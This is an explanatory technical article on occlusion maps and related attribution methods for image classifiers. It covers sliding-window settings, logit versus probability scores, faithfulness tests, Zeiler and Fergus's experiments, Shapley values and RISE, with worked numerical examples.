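# Occlusion maps and stimulus ranking for image classifiers: how to make them, how to test them and where they fail

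## What these methods ask of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or the name of a disease. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through many steps of simple arithmetic, using constants (the weights) learned from labelled examples. Nobody can read through the weights and see why a particular photograph got its label. People use occlusion maps and stimulus ranking to work out what in a picture a decision depends on by experimenting with the inputs. To make an occlusion map, you hide the image a piece at a time and record how far the score for one label falls. In stimulus ranking, you run many images, video frames or patterns of random noise through the classifier and study those with the highest scores.

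### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as an array of whole numbers. *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, gives the example of a picture of 800 by 600 pixels with three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. That makes 1.44 million numbers. For each class, the simplest kind of classifier multiplies every number by a weight specific to that class, then adds up the products and a constant.

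The lecture's example is a toy image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. In a model this small, each pixel's contribution to the score is easy to see. Setting the pixel of value 231 to 0 (black) lowers the dog score by 300.3, while doing the same to the pixel of value 24 lowers it by only 50.4. The drops for all four pixels form an occlusion map, and together with the constant they add up exactly to the score.

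A deep network generally has no fixed weight that links a pixel to a class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that accepts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and chooses among 1,000 classes. Its early layers slide small learned filters over the previous layer's output and set negative results to zero. Some of these layers then keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The last few layers combine the remaining values into one number per class. Because of the zeroing and the maxima, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the other pixels.

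The numbers that come out at the end are the logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and means little by itself. A function called softmax turns the whole set into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by their sum, which makes them add up to 1. With s_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its probability,

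p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

where k runs over all the classes. In the Stanford lecture's example, a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 3.2 for "cat", and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier gets this one wrong.

"Score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the two can behave differently when part of an image is hidden, because a class's probability depends on every other class's logit as well as its own. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits to generate images that represent a class, because a procedure that raises a class's probability can succeed just by lowering the logits of rival classes. Occlusion can have the same effect. Suppose that hiding a region of the cat photograph leaves the cat logit at 3.2 but lowers the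 leading rival's from 5.1 to 2.0. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.13 to 0.76, although the evidence for a cat has not changed.

Probabilities also flatten out near 1. If a class has a logit of 12 and its two rivals have logits of 0, hiding a region that lowers the first logit by 3 reduces the class's probability by about 0.0002, and the map is almost blank. The logit avoids both effects, but it leaves out the competition between classes that determines which label wins. The difference between two logits better explains why the classifier chose one label over another, and it can be computed from probabilities alone, because log p_a − log p_b = s_a − s_b.

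In some classifiers, the classes do not compete at the output. When an image may contain several objects, designers often replace softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each class, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) uses a sigmoid for everyday photographs with several labels and softmax for brain scans with one label each.

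### Three questions for a black box

Treating a classifier as a black box means feeding it inputs, reading its outputs and using nothing else. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) lists what this excludes: "no gradients, no internal activations, no architecture-specific hooks". The approach is attractive because it is general. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that an explanation method should work on any model, including models that do not exist yet, which also lets people compare very different classifiers on equal terms.

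Scanning a single image with a small occluder takes hundreds of runs of the network, according to Bau (2024) in *Salience Maps*. Even with unlimited computing, methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs can't distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, find that much of the literature assumes models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend this assumption, but anyone who reads a black-box result as an account of a model's reasoning has accepted some version of it.

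Within those limits, an experimenter can ask three different questions about a classifier, and much confusion comes from mistaking the answer to one for the answer to another.

Occlusion is used to find which part of an image moved a particular score. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network had found the object in a photograph or was relying on the surroundings, so they moved a grey square across the picture and watched the probability of the correct class. The effect of covering a region R of an image x is measured as the score of x minus the score of x with R covered. The result holds for one image, one class and one way of covering the region. It may not carry over to another photograph of the same animal because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, features that matter to a model overall may not matter in a given case, and the reverse. Occlusion also can't capture everything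 a model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tint is everywhere, so no list of present and absent patches can express what the model responds to.

*Which inputs score highest?* The experimenter computes a score for each image in a collection and sorts the images by score. The result describes the model over that collection, and a different collection may give a different impression, since a pattern that occurs in none of the images cannot appear at the top. The ranking also doesn't show which part of each image produced its score. Zeiler and Fergus had this problem with a single unit inside their network. The nine image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common, until the two researchers traced the unit's activity back to the pixels and found that it responded to the grass in the background. That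 tracing required access to the network's internals. Someone without that access could instead make an occlusion map of each top-ranked image, which is a separate experiment with its own weaknesses.

*Which pixel patterns go with a class across many random inputs?* To find out, the experimenter feeds the model noise, records which class it assigns to each pattern and averages the patterns for each class. Each average is called a classification image. A bright patch in its upper left means that, across all the noise, brightness there tended to go with that class. Although the average looks like a picture, its coordinates are only positions in the input frame, so it doesn't show where the evidence lies in a particular photograph, such as one of a dog on a beach.

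Gradient-based maps, such as those of Simonyan and colleagues, need access to the network's internals because they use a single backward pass to compute the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. They measure the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while occlusion measures the effect of removing it. The two methods can disagree even on the four-pixel toy image. When pixels are ranked by the gradient of the dog score, the pixel of value 24 comes first because its weight of 2.1 is the largest, but when they are ranked by blackening them one by one, the pixel of value 231 comes first.

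### What makes a map faithful

Each of these methods produces a picture, which may not represent the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Two papers give more concrete definitions for maps of images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, requires a map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses an experimental definition, in which the regions that a map ranks as important should affect the output "under a specified intervention".

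An occlusion map accurately records how much the classifier's score fell when a grey square covered each part of the image. Inferring from this how the classifier uses those parts when nothing is covered is less reliable, because the classifier may have reacted to the square itself, or the hidden region may have mattered only in combination with another one.

Faithfulness is easy to mix up with three other properties.

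Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. If it is given a husky in the snow, a faithful map of its decision marks the snow and leaves the dog unmarked. The map looks wrong to a viewer who expects it to mark the ears and muzzle, but it correctly shows a flaw in the classifier.

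The opposite error, trusting a map because it looks right, is harder to notice. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that an edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces outlines strikingly similar to the output of some popular gradient-based methods. An outline of a bird can therefore look like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if the network ignored the bird.

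Asking people whether a map looks right therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though the highlights were arbitrary.

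A related property is localisation, the agreement between a map and the position of the labelled object. It is popular because it is easy to measure. In the pointing game, for instance, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the outline that a person drew. But as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note, annotations exist for the location of a target and not for attribution. A radiologist can outline a tumour but not the evidence that a network relied on. The map of snow in the husky photograph is faithful but fails the pointing game. A map can also localise well and be unfaithful. Akter and colleagues used a brain-scan dataset in which, as earlier researchers had shown, the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including cues tied to the anatomy and to the choice of slice. If a classifier relied on those cues, a map that highlighted only the tumour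 would earn a perfect localisation score but misdescribe the classifier.

Accuracy describes the classifier rather than the map. A map can be faithful to a wrong decision, and that is often the map a developer most needs. Even when a classifier is highly accurate, a faithful map of it may not look sensible. Akter and colleagues trained two versions of a network on those scans, and both classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly. But the brightest point of the accompanying maps fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. The maps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. The networks may have used something other than the tumour, or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented networks that did use it. Akter and colleagues are careful not to choose between these explanations, and the accuracy figures can't show which is right.

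Checking whether a map is right would require an independent record of what the model relied on, and no such record exists for a network trained on real photographs. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a picture of ramen that a network labels "soup bowl". One method's map suggests that the network relied on the eggs and chopsticks, another's that it relied on the shape of the bowl and some of the ingredients, and nothing in the picture shows which is right. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deletion and insertion curves, which track the score as pixels are removed from or added to an image in the order that a map ranks them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about text: the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

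Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. Any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails, and a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" will nearly always be "unfaithful". For occlusion, the degree of faithfulness depends first on basic settings, such as the size of the square and how far it moves at each step.

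## Making an occlusion map with a sliding window

The usual way to make an occlusion map is to slide a square window across the image and hide whatever lies under it. The method has only a few settings, but each affects the map, sometimes enough to change what a reader concludes from it.

### The procedure

Take an image H pixels high and wide, a window of k by k pixels, and a step of s pixels, called the stride.

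1. Run the classifier on the untouched image and note the score of the class you are interested in.
2. In a copy of the image, replace the k by k square in the top left corner with the fill, such as plain grey. (The choice of fill has a section of its own below.)
3. Run the classifier on the copy, subtract the new score from the original one, and store the difference along with the window's position.
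4. Start again from a clean copy with the window s pixels further right. At the end of a row, return to the left edge and move down s pixels. Stop when the window reaches the bottom right corner.
5. Combine the stored differences into a map.

Implementations vary most in the last step. When the stride is smaller than the window, several windows cover each pixel. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, gives each pixel the average of the differences from all the windows that covered it. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* function for MATLAB keeps one value per window position and can enlarge this small grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which produces much of the enlarged map's smoothness.

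A third option is to add the differences up. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) do this in their extension of the method, *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*. They add each mask's value to all the pixels it covers, then divide the map by its total. With a regular sliding window, a sum favours the middle of the image. If H is 224, k is 32 and s is 8, a pixel near the middle lies under 16 windows and a corner pixel under only one. If every window lowered the score by the same amount, the averaged map would be flat, as it should be, but the summed map would be 16 times as bright in the middle as in the corners.

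### Cost and stride

The window fits into floor((H − k)/s) + 1 positions in each direction, where "floor" means rounding down. The number of runs is the square of that, plus one for the untouched image. For H = 224, k = 32 and s = 8, there are 25 positions in each direction and 626 runs. Halving the stride to 4 raises the total to 2,402, and a stride of 1 takes 37,250 runs. Three-dimensional medical scans need far more runs, since a cubic scan with the same settings as the first example has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 positions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) mentions that one earlier method of this kind could take hours for a single image.

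There are several ways to save time. Captum can send many occluded copies through the network in one batch, which makes better use of the hardware but doesn't reduce the number of runs. MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, lets the user restrict the scan to a box around the region of interest. Each occluded image differs from the original only under the window, so much of the arithmetic in the early layers is the same. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019) reuse that arithmetic in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, making the process up to 5 times faster with exact results and up to 35 times faster with approximate ones. Their method requires access to the network's internals, so someone who can only query the model can't use it.

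The formula counts only the windows that fit entirely inside the image, and these may not reach the far edges. The worked example in PyTorch's *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a 45-pixel window and a stride of 9. On a 224-pixel image, 20 whole windows reach only as far as pixel 216, so they would never hide the last eight rows and columns. Captum adds a final window and cuts it off at the edge of the image. Here that window is still 44 pixels wide, but with a 50-pixel window and a stride of 50 it would be only 24 pixels wide. Hiding less of the image usually lowers the score less, so the edge of the map may look unimportant only because the window there was smaller.

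A stride larger than the window leaves gaps that no window covers. A smaller stride still gives uneven coverage whenever it doesn't divide the window size exactly, according to xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow*. With that library's defaults, a 50-pixel window and a stride of 20, some pixels away from the edges lie under four windows and others under nine. Averaging over the windows corrects for the different counts, but summing leaves them in the map as a regular pattern.

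A stride that is too large can also make a map hard to read. MONAI's neighbouring windows used to overlap by a quarter of their width by default. kavin2003 (2025) reported in *Update default overlap value in occlusion_sensitivity to 0.6*, a code change that the project accepted in May 2025, that this setting produced severe grid patterns and made most maps unusable. Raising the overlap to 0.6 reduces the step for the library's standard 16-pixel window from 12 pixels to about 6, which roughly quadruples the number of model runs on a two-dimensional image. kavin2003 thought an overlap of 0.99 would be closer to the original method but chose 0.6 to limit the computation. The evidence was a handful of heatmaps compared by eye, which is enough to show that the grid pattern exists but not that 0.6 is the right value for other images.

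### Window size and resolution

The window size has a larger effect than the stride, as a small example shows. Divide an image into a 3 by 3 grid of patches and suppose that the classifier computes

score = 1 + 4 × (centre) + 2 × (middle right) − 1 × (top left)

where each bracket is 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. With everything visible, the score is 6. The top left patch counts against the class, and six of the nine patches have no effect at all.

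Hiding one patch at a time gives differences of 4 for the centre, 2 for the middle right, −1 for the top left and 0 for the rest, which match the values in the formula. A window two patches wide and two high, with a stride of one patch, fits into four positions. At the top left it hides the centre and the top left patch, and the score falls by 4 − 1 = 3. At the top right it hides the centre and the middle right patch, and the score falls by 6. The bottom left window lowers the score by 4 and the bottom right one by 6. The third column of the table shows the average for each patch over the windows that cover it.

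| Patch | True contribution | Average, whole windows only | Average, windows may overhang the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Top middle | 0 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Middle left | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Centre | 4 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Middle right | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom middle | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The centre, which matters most, gets (3 + 6 + 4 + 6)/4 = 4.75. The two right-hand corners get 6, although the classifier ignores them, because the only window that covers each corner also hides both of the patches that support the class. The top left patch is evidence against the class, but its score of +3 makes it look like evidence for it. The arithmetic and the four measured differences are correct. The error comes from giving each patch the effect of hiding four patches together.

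Part of the problem is that patches near the edge lie under fewer windows. If the window may extend past the image, it has 16 positions instead of four, and every patch lies under exactly four windows. In the last column of the table, which shows the result, the centre again has the largest value and the corners fall to 2, but the top left patch is 0 instead of −1. Uneven coverage still affects a wide border on larger images. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel window and a stride of 8, 38% of the pixels lie under fewer windows than those in the middle.

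The rest of the problem is blur, which remains even when the coverage is even. Suppose that the score is a sum of separate contributions, as in the example, and that the window moves one pixel at a time. Away from the edges, the value at a pixel is then a weighted sum of the contributions around it. A contribution dx columns and dy rows away gets the weight

(1 − |dx|/k) × (1 − |dy|/k)

as long as both distances are less than k, and zero otherwise. This weight is the share of the windows over one pixel that also cover the other. A single important pixel therefore spreads over a square 2k − 1 pixels wide, which is 63 pixels for a 32-pixel window. A smaller stride draws the blur more smoothly without making it any narrower. Only a smaller window can improve the resolution.

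In real networks, pixels interact, so their contributions don't simply add up, and this makes the sharing of credit harder to undo. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) expands the score as a Taylor series, a sum of terms for single pixels and for combinations of pixels. It proves that every pixel in a hidden patch is credited with the effects of all the pixels in that patch and their interactions. As *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) points out, a pixel can therefore get credit for an effect in which it plays no part. For example, a patch of sky can get credit for the tip of a bird's wing in the same window.

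Small windows can produce blank maps, although the points above seem to favour the smallest possible window. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) placed a picture of a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and scanned it with windows of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the three smallest windows gave blank maps, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the window until it was larger than the ball. It grew because a larger window touches the ball from more positions. Moved one pixel at a time, a 53-pixel window touches a 19-pixel ball from 19 + 53 − 1 = 71 positions along each axis. The blank maps may partly reflect the choice of score. Bansal and colleagues used the probability, which can stay almost unchanged near 1 when the logit falls, so a map of logits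 might not have been blank.

The same team then measured the effect on 1,735 photographs that all four of their networks had classified correctly. They compared the map for a 29-pixel window with the maps for the other four sizes, keeping the stride at 3. On average, changing the window size altered the maps more than changing the settings of two other popular methods altered theirs. Changing the window from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps nearly identical by a standard measure of image similarity, but the error in locating the object still varied by about 10% of its average. A small difference between two methods on a localisation test may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of window size.

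Ancona and colleagues show a photograph whose main subject stands out in the occlusion map only with larger windows. A small window may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it. No single size suits every image, and the researcher usually doesn't know in advance how large the relevant feature is.

Many people nevertheless want a default mask size. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made maps of a photograph of a cat and a dog with masks of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels. They preferred 35 pixels, about a sixth of the width of a typical 224-pixel input, as a good trade-off "between sharp results and a smooth appearance". This is a judgement about how the maps look, illustrated with one class, "tiger cat", in one photograph. It isn't evidence that a 35-pixel mask gives the most faithful map, even for that photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues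 also used occlusion maps as the standard for judging the faithfulness of other methods, including Grad-CAM. Since the maps depend on the mask size, such comparisons may depend on it too.

Scanning with several window sizes is safer. On a 224-pixel image, windows of 16, 32 and 64 pixels, each with a stride of a quarter of its width, take 3,556 runs, most of them with the smallest window. A region that stands out at all three sizes is better supported than one that stands out at only one. If a region stands out only with the largest window, the network may depend on something bigger than the smaller windows, or the large window may have covered several things at once. Moving a small window through that region, or hiding the suspected objects one by one, can help distinguish these cases.

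### Choosing the class and the score

One scan can produce a map for every class, because each run of the classifier outputs all the class scores. MONAI returns all these maps together. The PyTorch tutorial uses a photograph for which the network's top three predictions include both a dog and a cat, so it makes sense to map what supports each. When a classifier makes a mistake, the most useful maps to compare are usually those for the label it chose and the correct label. If both maps use logits, subtracting one from the other shows which regions favoured the wrong label over the correct one.

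Some sources compute occlusion maps from logits and others from probabilities. Xplique, another attribution library, defines the map on the logit in its documentation, *Occlusion sensitivity*. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses the logit in its experiments and cites Zeiler and Fergus as the precedent, although their published maps show the probability of the correct class. For classifiers, MathWorks tells users to choose an output of the softmax layer, and MONAI applies softmax by default. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) studied networks that sort images of galaxies into lenses and non-lenses. They measured the effect of occlusion and other changes on the probability of the correct class because it is easy to interpret. They considered a logarithmic measure equally valid but harder to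 read, since it has no upper limit.

The drawback is that probabilities near 1 change little even when the logits change a lot. With two classes, the probability depends only on the lead, the amount by which one logit exceeds the other: p = 1/(1 + exp(−lead)). A lead of 8 gives a probability of 0.9997. If hiding a region halves the lead to 4, the probability falls by less than 0.02, to 0.982. In another image, the lead might start at 4 and hiding a region might reduce it to 0. The probability then falls from 0.982 to 0.5, a drop 27 times as large for the same change in the lead. Plotting software often stretches the colours to fit the values it receives, so the two maps may look equally vivid, and readers can't tell the large drop from the small one without a numerical scale.

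The difference between the two classes' log probabilities solves this problem because it equals the lead, but it needs precise probabilities. If a service rounds its outputs to three decimal places, 0.9997 becomes 1.000 and you can't recover the lead. Taking the logarithm of a single class's probability isn't enough, because log p also flattens out near 1. In the first image, it moves only from −0.0003 to −0.018.

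### Reading negative values

A negative value in the map means that the score rose when the window hid that region. The simplest explanation is that the region contained evidence against the class, like the top left patch in the 3 by 3 example. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, hiding the dog may raise the score for "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that such regions may contain other classes that confuse the network. If the score is a probability, it may have risen only because another class's logit fell, which can be checked by comparing the map with the logit map. The fill may also resemble the class or raise the score for some other reason.

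Negative values, which mark evidence against the class, are easy to lose. Plotting absolute values makes them look the same as evidence for the class, and cutting the scale off at zero removes them. A large window can remove them before plotting, as in the example, where the averaged map had no negative values.

Sign conventions also conflict. MathWorks subtracts the occluded score from the original score, so high values mark regions that support the class. MONAI's map contains the probability obtained with each region hidden, so *low* values mark the important regions. (Its documentation refers to "more negative" values, though a probability can't be negative.) Subtracting that map from the original probability converts it to the definition used here. Colours vary too. Blue marks evidence for the class in the occlusion maps of Selvaraju and colleagues, but red marks it in the usual scheme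 that Ancona and colleagues describe.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that researchers should publish a heatmap together with the choices that produced it. For a sliding window, those choices are the window size, the stride, the fill, the class, the score, how edges are treated, how overlapping windows are combined and what the sign means. With that list, another person can repeat the scan and check whether a striking feature of the map remains when the settings change.

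### The experiments of Zeiler and Fergus

The best-known occlusion maps are the ones Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013 for three test images. For each position of the grey square, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity in one feature map in the network's fifth layer. A feature map is the grid of values that a single learned filter produces. Zeiler and Fergus chose the feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image, so this part of the experiment required access to the network's internals.

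The first image shows a Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, with a tennis ball. For most positions of the square, the network's label was "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that class dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the label became "tennis ball". Since the ball is also in the picture, the new label shows that the network had evidence for both objects and that the dog's face determined which label it gave. A map of the "Pomeranian" probability alone would have shown the drop but not the new label.

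In the second image, a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. The third image contains several objects, and the classifier depended on a dog even though the strongest feature responded to human faces. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps. A feature can respond strongly without contributing much to the class, so inspecting the most active one is a poor substitute for testing the output.

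Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network was locating the objects and not just using their surroundings. The maps support that conclusion for these three images, subject to doubts about the grey square, but they can't show how often it holds. Even if the three images had been a random sample, three successes out of three would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a network that locates the object in only 37% of images. A few cases are enough to refute a universal claim, though, and the car and the third image are counterexamples to the idea that the strongest feature always reveals what the classifier depends on.

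A second experiment used occlusion to find out whether the network treats the same body part alike in different pictures. Zeiler and Fergus took five randomly drawn photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part in each, such as the left eye. For each image i they subtracted the layer's values after masking from its values before, which gave a list of changes ε_i. They then compared the signs of these changes between every pair of images:

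Δ = Σ_{i≠j} H(sign(ε_i), sign(ε_j))

H is the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists differ. A low value means covering the part changed the network's internal values in much the same way in each photograph. The control was the same procedure with masks at random places on the dogs.

In the fifth layer, the average was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts. Zeiler and Fergus interpret the lower values as a sign that the network had learned some correspondence between parts that nobody had built in. In the seventh layer, the difference almost disappeared, with averages of 0.068 to 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random parts. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds.

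Five photographs give only ten pairs, and the pairs aren't independent, because each photograph appears in four of them. In the fifth layer, the results for the eyes are well separated from the control. The result for the nose is less clear, because its reported range (0.079 ± 0.017) overlaps the control's (0.107 ± 0.017). In the seventh layer, the differences are much smaller than the reported spread, so we can't tell from the data whether any correspondence remains.

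The control also doesn't rule out an effect of position. The fifth layer retains coarse information about position, and in photographs of dogs facing the camera the left eye may often fall in a similar part of the frame. Masks over the left eye would then change similar entries in the list even if the network did not represent eyes, while random masks would fall in different places and change different entries. A stricter control would cover the same position in every photograph, whatever part of the dog was there.

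## Handling evidence spread over several regions

Hiding one region at a time can give regions the wrong credit even when it removes exactly what each region shows and changes nothing else. Two small examples show why. Let a and b indicate whether each of two image regions is visible (1) or hidden (0).

Let a and b each be 1 when their region is visible and 0 when it is hidden. If the score is max(a, b), either region is enough. A network might behave like this if it can recognise a dog from the face alone or from the body alone. Hiding just one region leaves the score at 1, so both regions get a credit of 0 and the occlusion map is blank, although the score depends entirely on these two regions. If the score is a × b, the network needs both regions. Hiding either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each region gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to 2, twice the original score.

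Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the max case with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Covering the first 1 doesn't change the answer, so the first value looks irrelevant. The second looks irrelevant for the same reason.

Real networks show the same pattern. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports photographs in which a small patch was enough for the network to classify the object, yet removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They then searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else was removed.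 In about 80% of the photographs, ten patches (roughly a fifth of the picture) or fewer were enough.

Some photographs had redundant evidence, with several such sets that had no patch in common. The paper's two summaries of the same search disagree on how many. One gives an average of 1.87 separate sets per image, with two as the most common number. The other reports a single set for 79% of images and two or more for about 18%, which implies an average near 1.2.

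Hiding regions in pairs would reveal the evidence in both two-region examples, but evidence can be spread over more than two regions. A grid of 49 patches has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples to test, and the results would still have to be combined into one number per patch.

### Shapley values

Game theory has a standard rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who achieve more or less depending on who else takes part. Here the players are regions of an image (they could also be the frames of a video), and the payoff v(S) is the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. Start with everything hidden and reveal the regions one at a time in some order, crediting each region with the change in score when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula, for region i among n regions that make up the set N,

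φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of regions that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With two regions, S is either empty or contains just the other region, each with weight 1/2. In the max case, region a adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. In the product case, it adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so it also gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Region b gets 0.5 in both cases by symmetry. An occlusion map records only what a region adds when it comes last, so it gives each region 0 in the max case and 1 in the product case. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) proves that credits from removing one item at a time are not Shapley values, except in degenerate cases.

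Štrumbelj and Kononenko cite a theorem that averaging over orders is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with everything hidden. Two regions that have the same effect in every combination must get equal credit. A region that never changes the score must get 0. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each region's credit must be the sum of its credits for those two scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same values from a different set of conditions. One of them, consistency, requires that a region's credit not fall if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

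These conditions don't make the values easy to interpret. The max and product cases get identical credits, so a Shapley map can't show whether either region would do or the network needs both. One extra number, the interaction, separates the cases:

v(both) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither)

It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for max and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the product.

A region with a high Shapley value doesn't necessarily belong in a short explanation. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that a region with a strong average contribution may be redundant with one already chosen, and *MinShap* (2026) notes that ranking features by Shapley value does not, in general, recover the best subset. For example, let the score be 0.7 × max(a, b) + 0.3 × c, where each variable is 1 if its region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The Shapley values are 0.35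 for a and b and 0.3 for c. Showing the top two regions, a and b, gives a score of 0.7, while showing a and c gives 1.

The credit each input gets also depends on what "hidden" means. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat a hidden input in "1 OR 1" as unknown, equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both inputs hidden, the chance that the answer is 1 is already 3/4. That leaves 1/4 for the two inputs to share, so each gets 1/8 instead of 1/2.

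Exact values require the score for every combination of regions. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations, but 49 patches have about 5.6 × 10^14, so with that many patches the values have to be approximated.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replace the sliding window with thousands of random masks, each of which hides about half of the image. The value of a pixel is the average score over the masks that keep it:

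S_i = E[ score(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1 ]

Here M is a random mask, M_i is its value at pixel i, and ⊙ means multiplying the image by the mask pixel by pixel. To estimate the average, the method multiplies each of N masks by the score it produced, adds up the results, and divides the sum by N times the average mask value.

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeping each cell with probability 0.5. They enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a 224 by 224 piece at a random offset. Multiplying the image by the mask fades the hidden parts to black with soft edges. They use a coarse grid because switching each pixel on or off independently would speckle the image, and a slight change in the pixels might then swing the output. It would also allow far too many possible masks to sample well. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another,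 compared with 626 runs for a sliding window with typical settings.

The same runs give a map for every class, as with a sliding window. In one of the paper's examples, a network detects a cow in a photograph of sheep. The maps show that the "sheep" label comes from the white sheep and the "cow" label from a black one.

In the max case, every mask that keeps region a scores 1, so a gets a value of 1, and so does b. A third region that the network ignores gets the average score over the four combinations of keeping or hiding a and b. Three of these score 1, so the irrelevant region gets 0.75. In the product case, a gets 0.5 and an irrelevant region gets 0.25. An irrelevant region in one image can therefore get a higher value than an essential region in another. Only the differences between regions in the same map are meaningful, and the difference between a and an irrelevant region is 0.25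 in both cases. Subtracting the average score over all masks brings the values of irrelevant regions to about zero.

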